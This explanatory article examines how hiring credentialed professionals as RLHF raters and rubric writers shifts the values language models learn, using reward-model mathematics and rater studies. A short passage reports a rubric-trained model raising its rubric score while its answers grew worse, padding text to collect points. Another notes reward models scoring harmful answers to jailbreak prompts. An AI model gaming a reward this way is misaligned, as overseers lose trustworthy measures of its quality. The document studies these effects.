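# How recruiting AI raters by credential affects the values a model learns

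## What does it mean to recruit AI raters by credential?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict text. It can then continue almost any piece of writing, but it is not yet much use as an assistant. Post-training is everything developers do to the model after this stage, and much of it depends on people paid to judge, rank and correct the model's answers, or to write down what a good answer should contain. Companies have called these workers annotators, labelers, contractors, tutors and experts. Here, "rater" means any of them, and a "rater pool" is the group of people whose judgments go into one training or evaluation dataset.

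In 2022 two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, recruited their raters mainly through general freelance platforms. By 2026 a sizeable industry was supplying such companies with physicians, lawyers, accountants and people with doctorates. Its recruiters often use a credential filter, which admits only people who hold a certain degree or licence or can prove a certain job history. Anyone without the credential relevant to the question is a lay rater, so a tax lawyer counts as one when the question is about chest pain.

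Suppose a user writes that she stopped taking an antidepressant last week, feels dizzy and wants to know what to do. A doctor knows that stopping suddenly often causes dizziness. A lay rater may not know this, and may prefer an answer that attributes the dizziness to a skipped breakfast. This is a skill gap, and it closes once someone tells the lay rater about withdrawal. Even then, the doctor may want an answer that first sends the user back to her prescriber, while the lay rater prefers one that explains her options and leaves the choice to her. This is a value gap, a difference that remains when both raters have the same facts. The doctor's preference would reflect a professional norm, a habit of judgment that people in a profession share about matters such as when to refer, disclose or warn.

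A rater pool's target population is the people whose judgments the pool should represent. For a general chatbot, these are roughly the people who use it. A pool has a tilt if its judgments differ from theirs consistently and in one direction. A credential filter might give a developer more skilled raters, shift the values in the training data, or do both. Ratings alone seldom settle which, because they show that a doctor preferred one answer to another, but not why.

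### How a judgment reaches the model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, which could only continue text, into InstructGPT, which was trained to follow users' instructions. Much later work builds on this method. Raters first wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them from about 13,000 prompts. Raters then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into pairs of a better and a worse answer, and these records are called preference data.

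OpenAI trained a separate model, called a reward model, on these pairs. Given a prompt and an answer, it returns a score that predicts how much the raters would like that answer compared with others. In the last step, InstructGPT answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored these answers using what it had learned from a few dozen raters, none of whom read the answers, and training pushed InstructGPT towards higher scores.

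Rubric writing is a more recent part of the job. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, and another model usually scores answers against it. In the antidepressant case, a rubric might give three points for naming withdrawal, which rewards knowledge, and two for telling the user to call her prescriber, which rewards a norm. That norm then applies to every answer scored with the rubric.

Developers, as well as raters, shape a model at this stage. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what developers publish about their methods, describes a growing reliance on feedback that models generate from objectives the developer has set. Developers also write the instructions that raters follow, and in 2022 those instructions already contained some fairly professional-sounding advice.

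### The pools of 2022

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and the researchers measured how often these judgments matched their own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7. The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement on flagging and ranking and 6 out of 7 for the written replies. None of the selection criteria that Ouyang and colleagues list concerned education or profession.

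Agreement screening means hiring or keeping raters according to how often they match the developer or one another. It catches carelessness, but it also filters values. For example, a rater who considers a political joke harmless loses points if the researchers labelled it sensitive. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned their model to the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers". They wanted a group of raters who could spot sensitive speech about many different groups, but for legal reasons they could not hire contractors on demographic criteria, so they asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt comfortable judging. By contrast, recruiters can ask for degrees and licences directly in the job listing.

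It is hard to tell whether the screening changed much. OpenAI hired a second group from the same vendors without screening it. These raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened raters, and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The researchers also divided the training raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on, so they had evidently learned more than the quirks of individual raters. But neither check would detect a bias shared by everyone these two vendors supplied.

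Nineteen of the raters, less than half the team, answered a voluntary survey. Ten had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification and seven had a master's, so about 90% of respondents were graduates. None had a doctorate. About half gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Roughly three quarters were under 35.

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022), Anthropic had raters chat with a model and choose between two replies at each turn. In one task they picked the more helpful and honest reply. In another they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful one. The researchers largely let the raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and did not filter on agreement. They later found that the raters agreed with Anthropic's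 staff only about 63% of the time.

What they did check was writing. About 20 people had produced some 80% of the data, and the researchers read these people's conversations and kept working with those who wrote in a varied and sophisticated way. They conjectured that such people would also be the better judges. This is a filter too, and one that probably favours schooling. The education figures at least point that way:

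| Highest education | OpenAI, InstructGPT raters (19 answers) | Anthropic, general raters (115 answers) | Anthropic, select raters (28 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No college degree | 10.5% | 34.8% | 17.9% |
| Bachelor's or college degree | 52.6% | 53.9% | 57.1% |
| Graduate or professional degree | 36.8% | 10.4% | 14.3% |
| Other or no answer | 0% | 0.9% | 10.7% |

The last column has 28 answers, so chance could explain much of the difference between Anthropic's two groups. Where the raters were recruited could also have affected the comparison, since roughly half of the select raters came from Upwork, while the general raters came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

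Bai and colleagues describe their Mechanical Turk raters as "master-qualified". This refers to "Masters", a badge that the platform gives workers based on their record there, and is unrelated to a master's degree. The table shows that only about one in ten of the general raters, who came from the population with the badge, had a graduate or professional degree.

Even so, this crowd was not representative of the public. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 324 American raters who tried to get harmful output from Anthropic's models. Their choices of the more harmful reply then trained a reward model for harmlessness. Of those who answered a survey, 66% had at least a college degree (the paper's table gives 74 of 115, or 64%), against 32.9% in the US census. These 115 answers match the general-rater column above line for line, so Anthropic's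 two papers appear to report the same survey and should not count as two confirmations. Anthropic had not required a degree, yet the share of graduates among respondents was about twice the national share. Comparing "crowd" raters with "expert" raters therefore mostly means comparing graduates with more specialised graduates.

Models could also learn professional norms from the instructions given to raters, which raters applied whatever their own occupation. Anthropic's extended instructions told raters that on important or sensitive questions the assistant should encourage the user to seek expert advice. One example they gave of a great response, about introducing a dog to a cat, ended by recommending a veterinarian, breeder or trainer in case of serious problems. OpenAI's instructions for its final evaluations allowed raters to prefer a much more helpful answer to a slightly more truthful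 or harmless one, except on "high stakes" matters such as therapy and medical or legal advice. A model from that period could therefore have learned to tell users to see a doctor from raters who weren't doctors.

### The market for experts

The case for hiring experts rests on what crowd raters did badly in 2022. Bai and colleagues did not expect their raters to check many facts, and the raters often preferred replies with web links even though the links did not work. Training on such choices teaches a model to look well-informed.

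Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data industry workers for a feature in The Verge, which Longreads has excerpted and 凤凰网 has published in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Dzieza reports that developers had begun to fear progress would level off. Chatbots trained on ratings sounded clever but were still too unreliable for much real work. Software was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. Nobody has a comparable test for a financial analysis or advertising copy, so developers set out to create such tests by paying professionals of all kinds billions of dollars to write exhaustive criteria for good work. This reasoning is convincing as far as skill is concerned. But the criteria also involve values, because where no objective test exists, whoever writes them decides part of what counts as good work.

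Mercor is one of the most prominent companies that supply credentialed raters. Its three founders started it in 2023 as a site that matched engineers abroad with technology firms, and began supplying professionals to AI developers when the developers kept asking for them. It reached a valuation of $10 billion. According to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026), it places tens of thousands of experts, including doctors, lawyers and social workers, in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors in the same way.

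Pay varies widely. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, which summarises a Bloomberg story of November 2025, gives rates of $20 to $185 an hour for contract work at Mercor, with listings ranging from medical secretaries to film directors. Surge AI offered up to $1,000 an hour to start-up chief executives and venture capital partners. Mercor was paying out more than $1.5 million a day at the time. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that, according to the company, this had risen to more than $4 million a day for 30,000 contractors by August 2026. That averages about $133 per person per day, which is an hour or two of work at the better professional rates, so for most of them this is presumably a side job or irregular work.

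A vendor reported these numbers about itself, so they call for caution, as do vendors' descriptions of their experts. Scale AI has claimed to have more than 700,000 people with master's degrees, doctorates or college degrees, a category wide enough to include most of Anthropic's general raters in 2022. Surge AI advertises lawyers who have argued before the Supreme Court, senior McKinsey consultants and musicians with platinum records, but the advertising doesn't show how many of its ratings these people produce.

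InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) describes a job listing in which Mercor sought an experienced financial adviser or wealth manager, or someone with one of three professional qualifications in financial planning, investment analysis or accounting, for $90 to $150 an hour. The work includes auditing how a model builds a portfolio, profiles a client's risk and plans withdrawals in retirement. Much of this is technical, and a lay rater would get it wrong. But how much risk a retired person should take depends on what she wants from her money, and advisers may have professional habits about this that their clients do not share.

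Elsewhere, the word "credential" covers a wide range of expertise. Dzieza found listings for chefs, archivists, private detectives, police sergeants and rental-counter clerks, among other occupations. One advertisement sought an expert in the humour of North Americans in their early to middle teens. The market has moved towards specialists, but companies still recruit generalists. Business Insider reported that Elon Musk's company xAI laid off about 500 workers in September 2025, mostly general "AI tutors", while planning a tenfold increase in specialist ones. Yet in November 2026 the science journalist John Horgan was invited to join Mercor's "Generalist Expert" network, as he recounts in *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (Horgan, 2026). Its members write prompts and reference answers and grade models on general reasoning.

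Lawyers who work as raters are also not a representative sample of their profession. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the workforce as professionals in the middle of layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time employees with side jobs, and recent holders of advanced degrees who cannot find work. A busy partner in a law firm has less reason to sign up than a lawyer who has just lost a job. Requiring a credential guarantees that raters have certain training, but a developer would have to test whether they judge as their profession does.

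A credential does not guarantee that the judgment is the rater's own. A retail specialist told Dzieza about a project that required her to write "stumpers", requests that the model fails at. Managers cut the time for each task from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off her monitoring software, asked two chatbots how to change her prompts so that the chatbots couldn't answer them, and asked another how to make the result look less AI-generated. Vendors strictly forbid this because they sell verified human expertise.

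A rater's credential may also match the task only loosely. Katya, a former journalist and content marketer in the same feature, had to rate conversations between a chatbot and real users, partly on whether the chatbot's tone was appropriate. Many of the users seemed to be Malaysian and Vietnamese people practising their English. A career in writing is a fair credential for judging prose, but a learner in Vietnam may well be a better judge of what tone suits them.

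### What developers disclose

Raters often do not know whose model they are training. Managers at Mercor told Katya only that the work was for "the client", projects run under code names, and contracts forbid raters who work out the client's identity from telling anyone, including colleagues. Information about the rater pools therefore has to come from the developers.

Chalkidis reviewed the public documents on six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to August 2025, using a list of ten questions, one of which concerned how the company hires, selects and prepares its raters. The documents mostly make clear what form the rating task took, but they contain little about how the developers choose and train raters or how the raters' backgrounds might affect the data. The more recent documents include less about how the companies collect human feedback. OpenAI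 and Anthropic published educational profiles of their raters in 2022, before the market for credentialed raters began to grow rapidly, and developers disclosed less as it grew.

Academic researchers describe their raters better, but they often omit social background, which matters most here. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, examined 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 in the main conferences and journals on language technology, covering 2,667 rating tasks. They used a language model to extract the details, and it matched a human-checked standard about as well as two human readers matched each other. That agreement was only moderate, so the counts are approximate. Papers frequently report how raters were recruited and how expert they were. They often leave out raters' training, pay, language proficiency and social background, and how far the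 raters agreed, especially in studies that evaluate models. Readers who know little more than that the raters were experts cannot separate the effect of a profession from that of age, class or country.

Ganguli and colleagues collected their demographic data anonymously, so they could not examine whether a rater's background affected the attacks, and that information cannot be recovered. Mercor, one of the new vendors, interviews its recruits, runs background checks on them and records their working time to the second. If a vendor and a developer joined such records to the ratings, they could compare how people with and without a credential rated the same answers. They could then give both groups the same facts and see which differences remained. Outsiders cannot run that comparison on the developers' data, so they have to rely on studies in which professionals and lay people judged the same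 cases, and on the answers that finished models give.

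## How do raters' judgments become a model's values?

Training often amplifies differences of opinion among raters, such as those between doctors and their patients. It can turn a narrow majority into an answer that the model gives nearly every time, and the share of professionals in the pool can decide which answer has the majority.

### From choices to scores

A reward model has to convert choices between answers into scores. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which resembles the rating system in chess. It assumes that every answer has a hidden quality, r, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their qualities:

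P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Let p be the share of comparisons in which the pool prefers A. Rearranging the formula gives the difference in reward, which is the logarithm of the odds that the pool prefers A:

r(A) − r(B) = ln[p / (1 − p)]

When raters split evenly, the odds are 1 to 1 and the gap is zero. When 80% prefer A, the odds are 4 to 1 and the gap is about 1.39.

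The developer then uses these rewards to change the language model itself. As Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, describe the standard method, training pushes the model towards high rewards while keeping it close to a reference model, typically the model as it was before this stage. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the model's probabilities for its answers move away from those of the reference model. A number called β sets the price of moving, so training seeks to maximise

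average reward − β × KL divergence

Researchers call a model's probabilities for its possible answers its policy, π. The policy that maximises this quantity is proportional to the reference policy times an exponential of the reward:

π(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer) × exp[r(answer) / β]

With only two possible answers, dividing the expression for A by the one for B gives the odds that the trained model picks A. Putting in the Bradley-Terry gap leaves a short formula:

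final odds of A = starting odds of A × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

Training thus raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β. If β is 0.2, that is the fifth power.

### A worked example

In the antidepressant question, answer A sends the user back to her prescriber first, and answer B leaves the choice to her. Suppose all the raters know about withdrawal, but professionals prefer A 80% of the time and lay raters prefer it 40% of the time (both figures are invented). A pool that is 10% professional would then prefer A 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 40% = 44% of the time, and a pool that is 90% professional would prefer it 76% of the time.

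Suppose also that the reference model is equally likely to give either answer, and that β is 0.2. The first pool's odds for A are 0.44/0.56, or 0.79. Their fifth power is 0.30, so the trained model picks A about 23% of the time. The second pool's odds are 3.17, and their fifth power is about 318, so the model picks A 99.7% of the time.

| Professionals in the pool | Pool prefers A | Trained model picks A (β = 0.2) |
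|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 12% |
| 10% | 44% | 23% |
| 20% | 48% | 40% |
| 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 52% | 60% |
| 90% | 76% | 99.7% |
| 100% | 80% | 99.9% |

The majority preference flips when professionals make up 25% of the pool. Near that point, small changes in hiring have large effects on the model. Raising the share of professionals from 20% to 30% moves the pool's preference by four points and the model's behaviour by about twenty, although nobody in either group has changed their mind. With β = 1, the model would reproduce the raters' odds and pick A 44% or 76% of the time, depending on the pool. As β falls towards zero, the model gets closer to giving the majority's answer every time.

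The example makes strong assumptions: there are only two answers, every rater does the same number of comparisons, the reward model learns the pool's preferences exactly, and training reaches the optimum. β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, which developers may adjust, so 0.2 is an illustration, not a typical setting. In practice, training usually stops short of the optimum, and later stages may partly undo its effects.

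The starting odds matter too. If the reference model gives B four times as often as A, the model's preference flips at about 42% professionals instead of 25%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) examines an extreme case, in which the reference model favours one answer by 99 to 1. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training.) In that case, the method can cause "preference collapse", where the model discards minority opinions. The starting model can even outweigh the raters, so recruiting professionals does not guarantee that the model will adopt their preferences. By the formula, at β = 1, a pool that prefers A 76% of the time would move a model that began at 99 to 1 against A only to choosing A about 3% of the time.

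Real reward models also exaggerate agreement before β has any effect. Developers often ask several people to judge the same pair and keep only the majority's choice. With three raters drawn at random from the 90% pool, the majority prefers A about 85% of the time, compared with 76% for a single rater. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recovered the individual judgments behind two preference datasets and found that raters diverged on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. Standard reward models favoured one answer about as strongly on these pairs as on pairs where the raters agreed, even when trained on every individual judgment.

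Most of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined by hand were about things like length, format or an unclear request, and only a minority involved errors. In about one in ten, the raters differed over how technical the answer should be. Specialists and lay people might well disagree about this, but the study did not compare them.

A reward model also has to score answers to questions that no rater saw. If raters reward answers that refer the user to a professional in questions about medicines, the model may learn to reward them in questions about diet or sleep as well. This generalization, which the two-answer formula leaves out, could spread a norm well beyond the subjects that doctors were hired to rate.

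### How a reward model counts votes

Raters in a pool want different things, but the Bradley-Terry model treats their choices as if one person with slightly inconsistent tastes had made them all. The reward model does not learn who made which choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for information that affects the ratings but never reaches the reward model. A rater's profession is hidden context unless the developer supplies it to the model.

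They proved that a single reward model fitted to such data ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that the pool prefers an answer to each of the others. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks lower. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, so a real reward model will only approximate the result.

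Each comparison therefore works like a vote, and a group's weight is its share of the comparisons, which can differ from its share of the raters. A few raters produced most of Anthropic's 2022 data, so a developer could hire a pool balanced by profession and still give one profession most of the votes.

With more than two answers, the one the majority prefers may not get the highest reward. Suppose there is a third answer, C, a general leaflet about withdrawal. Professionals supply 60% of the comparisons and always rank the answers A, B, C, while lay raters always rank them B, C, A. A is preferred to each rival 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 60%. B is preferred to A 40% of the time and to C every time, so its Borda count is the average, 70%. B therefore gets the highest reward, although most judgments favour A over B. If the professionals pretended to like B least, its count would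 fall to 40% and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can thus have a reason to misreport their preferences.

A vote also leaves out how much the voter cares. In the paper's main example, a company builds a college admissions assistant and asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Most of the customers are well off and prefer other content. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, which slightly improves the answers for most customers but badly hurts the students who need the money. The paper also proves that no method can always recover the average benefit of an answer from comparisons alone, no matter how many comparisons it has. Some developers do ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer. Anthropic's early scale had eight points, but Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning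 from Human Feedback* that training reduced the ratings to a choice between two answers.

This could count against professionals as easily as for them. Suppose a warning mildly irritates most users but saves a few from serious harm. A pool of mostly lay raters may vote it down, overruling the physicians who know about those few cases. Giving more weight to strong preferences would help here, but Siththaranjan and colleagues caution that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

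They also tested the effect of mixing Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings from 2022. They gave reward models pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness ratings scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of the pairs, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness ratings and 25.1% for one trained on both. The two sets of raters differed in their instructions, not their professions, but the experiment shows that a single reward model can blend incompatible standards into one that neither set was told to apply.

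A reward model can instead predict a range of scores for each answer, where a wide range is a sign that people may disagree about it. Using a cautious score from the low end of that range cut the 25.1% to 13.4% in the best case, and the model judged helpfulness almost as well. A developer would still need records of the raters' professions to find out whether the disagreement is between professionals and everyone else.

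### Filters that look neutral

The developer changes the composition of a pool again when deciding which judgments to keep. Lambert describes buying preference data in weekly batches, where the buyer uses the first weeks to calibrate the work and expects to discard a larger share of the early data. One of the datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied had left out high-disagreement examples from its public version. Like InstructGPT's agreement screening, these steps can remove a minority view along with careless work.

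*RLTHF* (2025) reversed the human choices that a model scored as wrong, which made up 25% of one dataset and 20% of another. Models trained on the altered data improved more than models trained on the original data, so the reversals probably corrected more mistakes than they introduced. But an unusual value and an accidental click look the same in the data. If most raters are professionals, some of the reversed choices may have been lay raters' preferences rather than errors.

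Filtering for consistency seems safer, since raters need only agree with themselves. Raters do sometimes contradict themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe a rater who scored two differently worded requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0 on a scale of harm. When two prompts meant the same thing, one in six pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

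They then calculated how much each rater's scores varied among prompts on one theme, compared with randomly chosen prompts. Raters who were more consistent than the median gave harm scores about 13 points higher, so filtering for consistency unintentionally selected stricter raters. The researchers simulated panels of five raters and report that filtering out the inconsistent ones reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

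The headline percentage may combine two groups that an appendix counts separately, the 17 prompts that changed sides when only consistent raters voted and the 11 that changed when only inconsistent raters did. The consistency filter could also remove discerning raters along with careless ones, because someone who scores a harmless question about drugs low and a dangerous one high will vary more within that theme than someone who scores both high. The researchers did not test whether the filter changes a trained reward model.

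Education did not predict how consistent the 97 raters in this analysis were, and age, income and politics were not useful predictors either. On this evidence, filtering raters for consistency would not favour graduates, and requiring a degree would not make the raters more consistent. The study measured general education, however, so it does not show whether professional licences predict consistency. A psychiatrist, for example, might be very consistent about antidepressants but no more consistent than anyone else about reactors.

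### What vague principles leave open

Instructions limit a rater's influence only where they give a clear answer. Buyl and colleagues give the example of a user who is tired and has trouble concentrating. The rater's principles are to be accurate, refer people to experts and reduce the user's anxiety. If accuracy comes first, the best reply may list depression, diabetes and a brain tumour. If referral comes first, the user hears little beyond "see a doctor", and if reducing anxiety comes first, she hears that she is probably fine. All three replies follow from the same principles ranked differently, and a profession may teach its members one ranking.

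To measure how often this happens, the researchers applied 21 general principles, such as being helpful and avoiding cruelty, to pairs of answers from two public datasets. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide which answer each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. In many others, no principle favoured either answer, which leaves the choice entirely to the rater.

When all the principles that favored an answer favored the same one, the original human raters still chose the other answer 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's harmlessness data and 14.4% of the time in the other dataset. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary. That seems too harsh, because the raters had never seen this list of principles, and GPT-4o may have misapplied some of them. The high frequency of cases where the principles leave the answer open is better evidence of raters' discretion, because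 raters can follow their own habits in those cases. The datasets do not show whether doctors or lawyers would judge those cases differently from other people.

More detailed instructions leave less room, but then somebody has to write the details. Developers are increasingly paying professionals to do this.

### When a professional writes the criteria

When many people rank answers, other people's votes dilute each person's choices. A rubric can remove that protection against one person's influence. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one common way to score answers with a rubric. An AI judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Under the antidepressant rubric, which gives three points for withdrawal and two for the referral, an answer that includes only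 withdrawal earns 3/5, or 0.6, and one that includes both earns 1.

In the main experiments, the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, the judge scored them, and training made the better-scoring answers more likely. Even if 60% of lay raters would have preferred to leave out the referral, the reward would not reflect their preference, because it depends only on the judgment of whoever wrote the rubric.

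Each rubric author can also affect the scores of a very large number of answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric training, used 64 prompts per step, eight answers per prompt and 300 steps, for a total of 153,600 scored answers in a run. Someone who had written 5% of the rubrics would determine the scores of nearly 7,700 answers without reading any of them.

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) describe in unusual detail how professionals write such criteria in *PRBench*. Scale AI recruited 182 people to create 1,100 tasks in law and finance and 19,356 criteria for judging the answers, or about 106 criteria per person. Everyone who worked on law had a law degree. Those who worked on finance had a master's degree, a professional qualification in investment analysis or at least six years' experience. PRBench is used to test models, but its criteria have the same format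 as those used in training. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces how rubrics have moved from testing models to training them.

The experts who wrote the tasks based them on their own work and on questions from clients. For each task they wrote between 10 and 30 criteria that a judge could mark true or false, and gave each a weight from −10, for something severely harmful, to +10, for something essential. A second expert reviewed and edited the work. Finally, independent experts marked whether they agreed that each criterion was accurate, relevant and well constructed, and they agreed 93.9% of the time.

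That is good evidence against plain mistakes. An independent lawyer would probably notice a criterion that cited the wrong statute, confused two deadlines or had nothing to do with the question. The check is much weaker at finding missing criteria, because the experts judged the existing ones and did not write their own lists for comparison. Agreement that a criterion belongs in the rubric also does not show that it deserves eight points instead of three.

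Having a second expert check the criteria cannot reveal a norm that the whole profession shares. One of PRBench's categories for law rewards answers that flag their limitations, include disclaimers where necessary and respect the rules on "unauthorized practice of law", which reserve certain legal work for licensed lawyers. Nearly half of the legal tasks (47%) represent questions from non-experts. A lawyer may regard a warning to seek counsel as basic protection, while a tenant who cannot afford counsel may find that she got the warning instead of the help she needed. If every lawyer supported the criterion and every tenant opposed it, review by a second lawyer would still show 100% agreement, so tenants would also have to review it for the disagreement to appear.

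The experts agreed less when they applied the criteria. On 101 tasks, two experts marked whether each criterion was present in answers from AI models. Their agreement was 0.589 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So professionals can disagree about whether an answer satisfies a criterion that nearly all of them would approve.

The model may also learn something the experts did not intend. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on medical rubrics raised a small model's score on detailed rubrics of the same kind from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, which the training never used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which required it not to bury the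 referral in a long text.

The researchers mostly attribute the loss to adding up points. If a correct decision about urgency earns as much as a reminder to drink water, a model can make up for missing the decision by including more reminders. Grouping the same criteria and requiring the model to satisfy each group as a whole recovered about a third of the loss. The researchers trained without a KL penalty by default, so the formula for β does not describe these runs. Adding a stronger penalty restored the score only when it stopped the model from learning.

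Disclaimers and advice to see a specialist are easier to produce than good clinical judgment, so a model trained on experts' rubrics could learn a profession's stock phrases faster than its judgment. It could then use those phrases more often than doctors do.

### Does AI feedback make the raters unimportant?

Developers can now replace many human judgments with automatic ones, which might seem to make their choice of raters less important. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, the company writes a list of principles and a model uses them to criticise and revise its own answers. The model also chooses between pairs of answers, using one of the principles each time. The principles replace much of the work of raters who once decided which answer was less harmful. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the result without a rater.

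AI can write rubrics too. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on medical questions, using rubrics written by physicians or by AI, and tested them on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. The model trained on physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%. Models trained on AI-written rubrics scored 35.9% when the AI had seen a reference answer for each question and 32.0% when it had not. The first two scores are too close to prove that the AI wrote better rubrics, but they show that developers can save a great deal of physicians' time.

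Experts influenced the experiment through the reference answers, which stood in for their guidance, and through the test, which measured success by physicians' criteria. An AI that writes rubrics well by this standard has learned to anticipate what physicians reward. The experiment did not test whether patients would have rewarded the same things.

An AI rater is not neutral either. Buyl and colleagues compared how different raters ranked 21 principles. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked more than a third of the pairs of principles in the opposite order from the human raters in Anthropic's data, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, did so for about half. The exact figures deserve little weight, because these are older models and the study also used GPT-4o to interpret what each principle implied. But replacing people with a model clearly changed the priorities. A model used as a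 rater has itself been post-trained, so it may pass on the preferences of earlier raters about whom its new user knows nothing.

According to Lambert, it is unknown how much of the preference data in the latest models comes from humans and how much from AI, though professional workforces still produce the datasets for the most popular models. Much of the other human work is now writing prompts and tasks at the limit of what models can do. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that human preferences may become less central overall, but argue that they remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

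When AI takes over the judging, a few expert decisions can have more influence than before, because they determine which AI is used. Akyürek and colleagues compared candidate AI judges with their lawyers and finance professionals, and found that OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other (0.603 against 0.589). It was also cheaper to run, so they chose it to grade the answers of 20 models. This is agreement screening again, applied to an AI judge with professionals as the standard.

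## What do people with the same credential share, and where do they disagree?

Choosing an AI judge because it agrees with professionals assumes that professionals have a common view. People with the same credential share a body of knowledge. They may also resemble one another because certain kinds of people enter the profession, because they learn certain habits from training and the law, or because only some of them sign up to rate AI answers.

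### Who enters a profession

Politics is the best-documented example, because US campaign donations are public. *The Political Ideologies of American Lawyers* (Bonica, Chilton and Sen, 2015) matched a national directory of lawyers to a database that scores donors by who received their money, from about −2 (most liberal) to 2 (most conservative). About 43% of the listed lawyers had donated, roughly ten times the rate in the general population. The 395,254 lawyers in the main analysis averaged −0.31, compared with −0.05 for all donors, and 62% were to the left of the midpoint between the two parties in Congress.

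Many lawyers are still conservative. The scores have one peak near Bill Clinton's and a smaller one near Mitt Romney's, with relatively few lawyers in between. Lawyers in California and New York lean left, while the average lawyer in Texas or Alabama is conservative. Women, government lawyers and public defenders were more liberal than other lawyers, while law firm partners and people with long careers were more conservative. In *The Legal Academy's Ideological Uniformity*, Bonica, Chilton and colleagues (2018) found that 15% of law professors were conservative, compared with 35% of lawyers, and an 11-point gap remained after they accounted for personal background. Requiring a law degree admits all these groups, so the politics of the rater pool will depend on which of them apply.

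Hiring "experts" does not consistently favour one political side. Among political donors, lawyers were more conservative than technology workers, journalists and academics, but more liberal than accountants, bankers and doctors. Doctors' politics are changing, however. *Physician activism in American politics* reports that among practising doctors in Florida, 58% of those who graduated in 1960 were registered Republicans and 24% were Democrats, compared with 24% and 41% of those who graduated in 2012. This does not prove that the newer doctors entered medical school with different views, since people's politics may also change as they age.

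### The same patient, different advice

Political differences among professionals matter because they can affect their work. In 2015 Eitan Hersh and Matthew Goldenberg, a political scientist and a psychiatrist at Yale, used voter records to look up the party of American primary care doctors, and mailed a survey to 1,529 of them. According to MinnPost (2016), 233 completed it. The doctors read about nine new patients, each with a different health issue, and rated how serious each issue was from 1 to 10. Democrats and Republicans differed by about 2.5 points on three of the issues. Democrats worried more about a father who kept guns in a home with small children, and Republicans worried more about marijuana use and past abortions. Infectious Disease News' *Physicians’ Political Beliefs May Impact Patient Care* (2016) reports no such gaps on alcohol, obesity or helmets.

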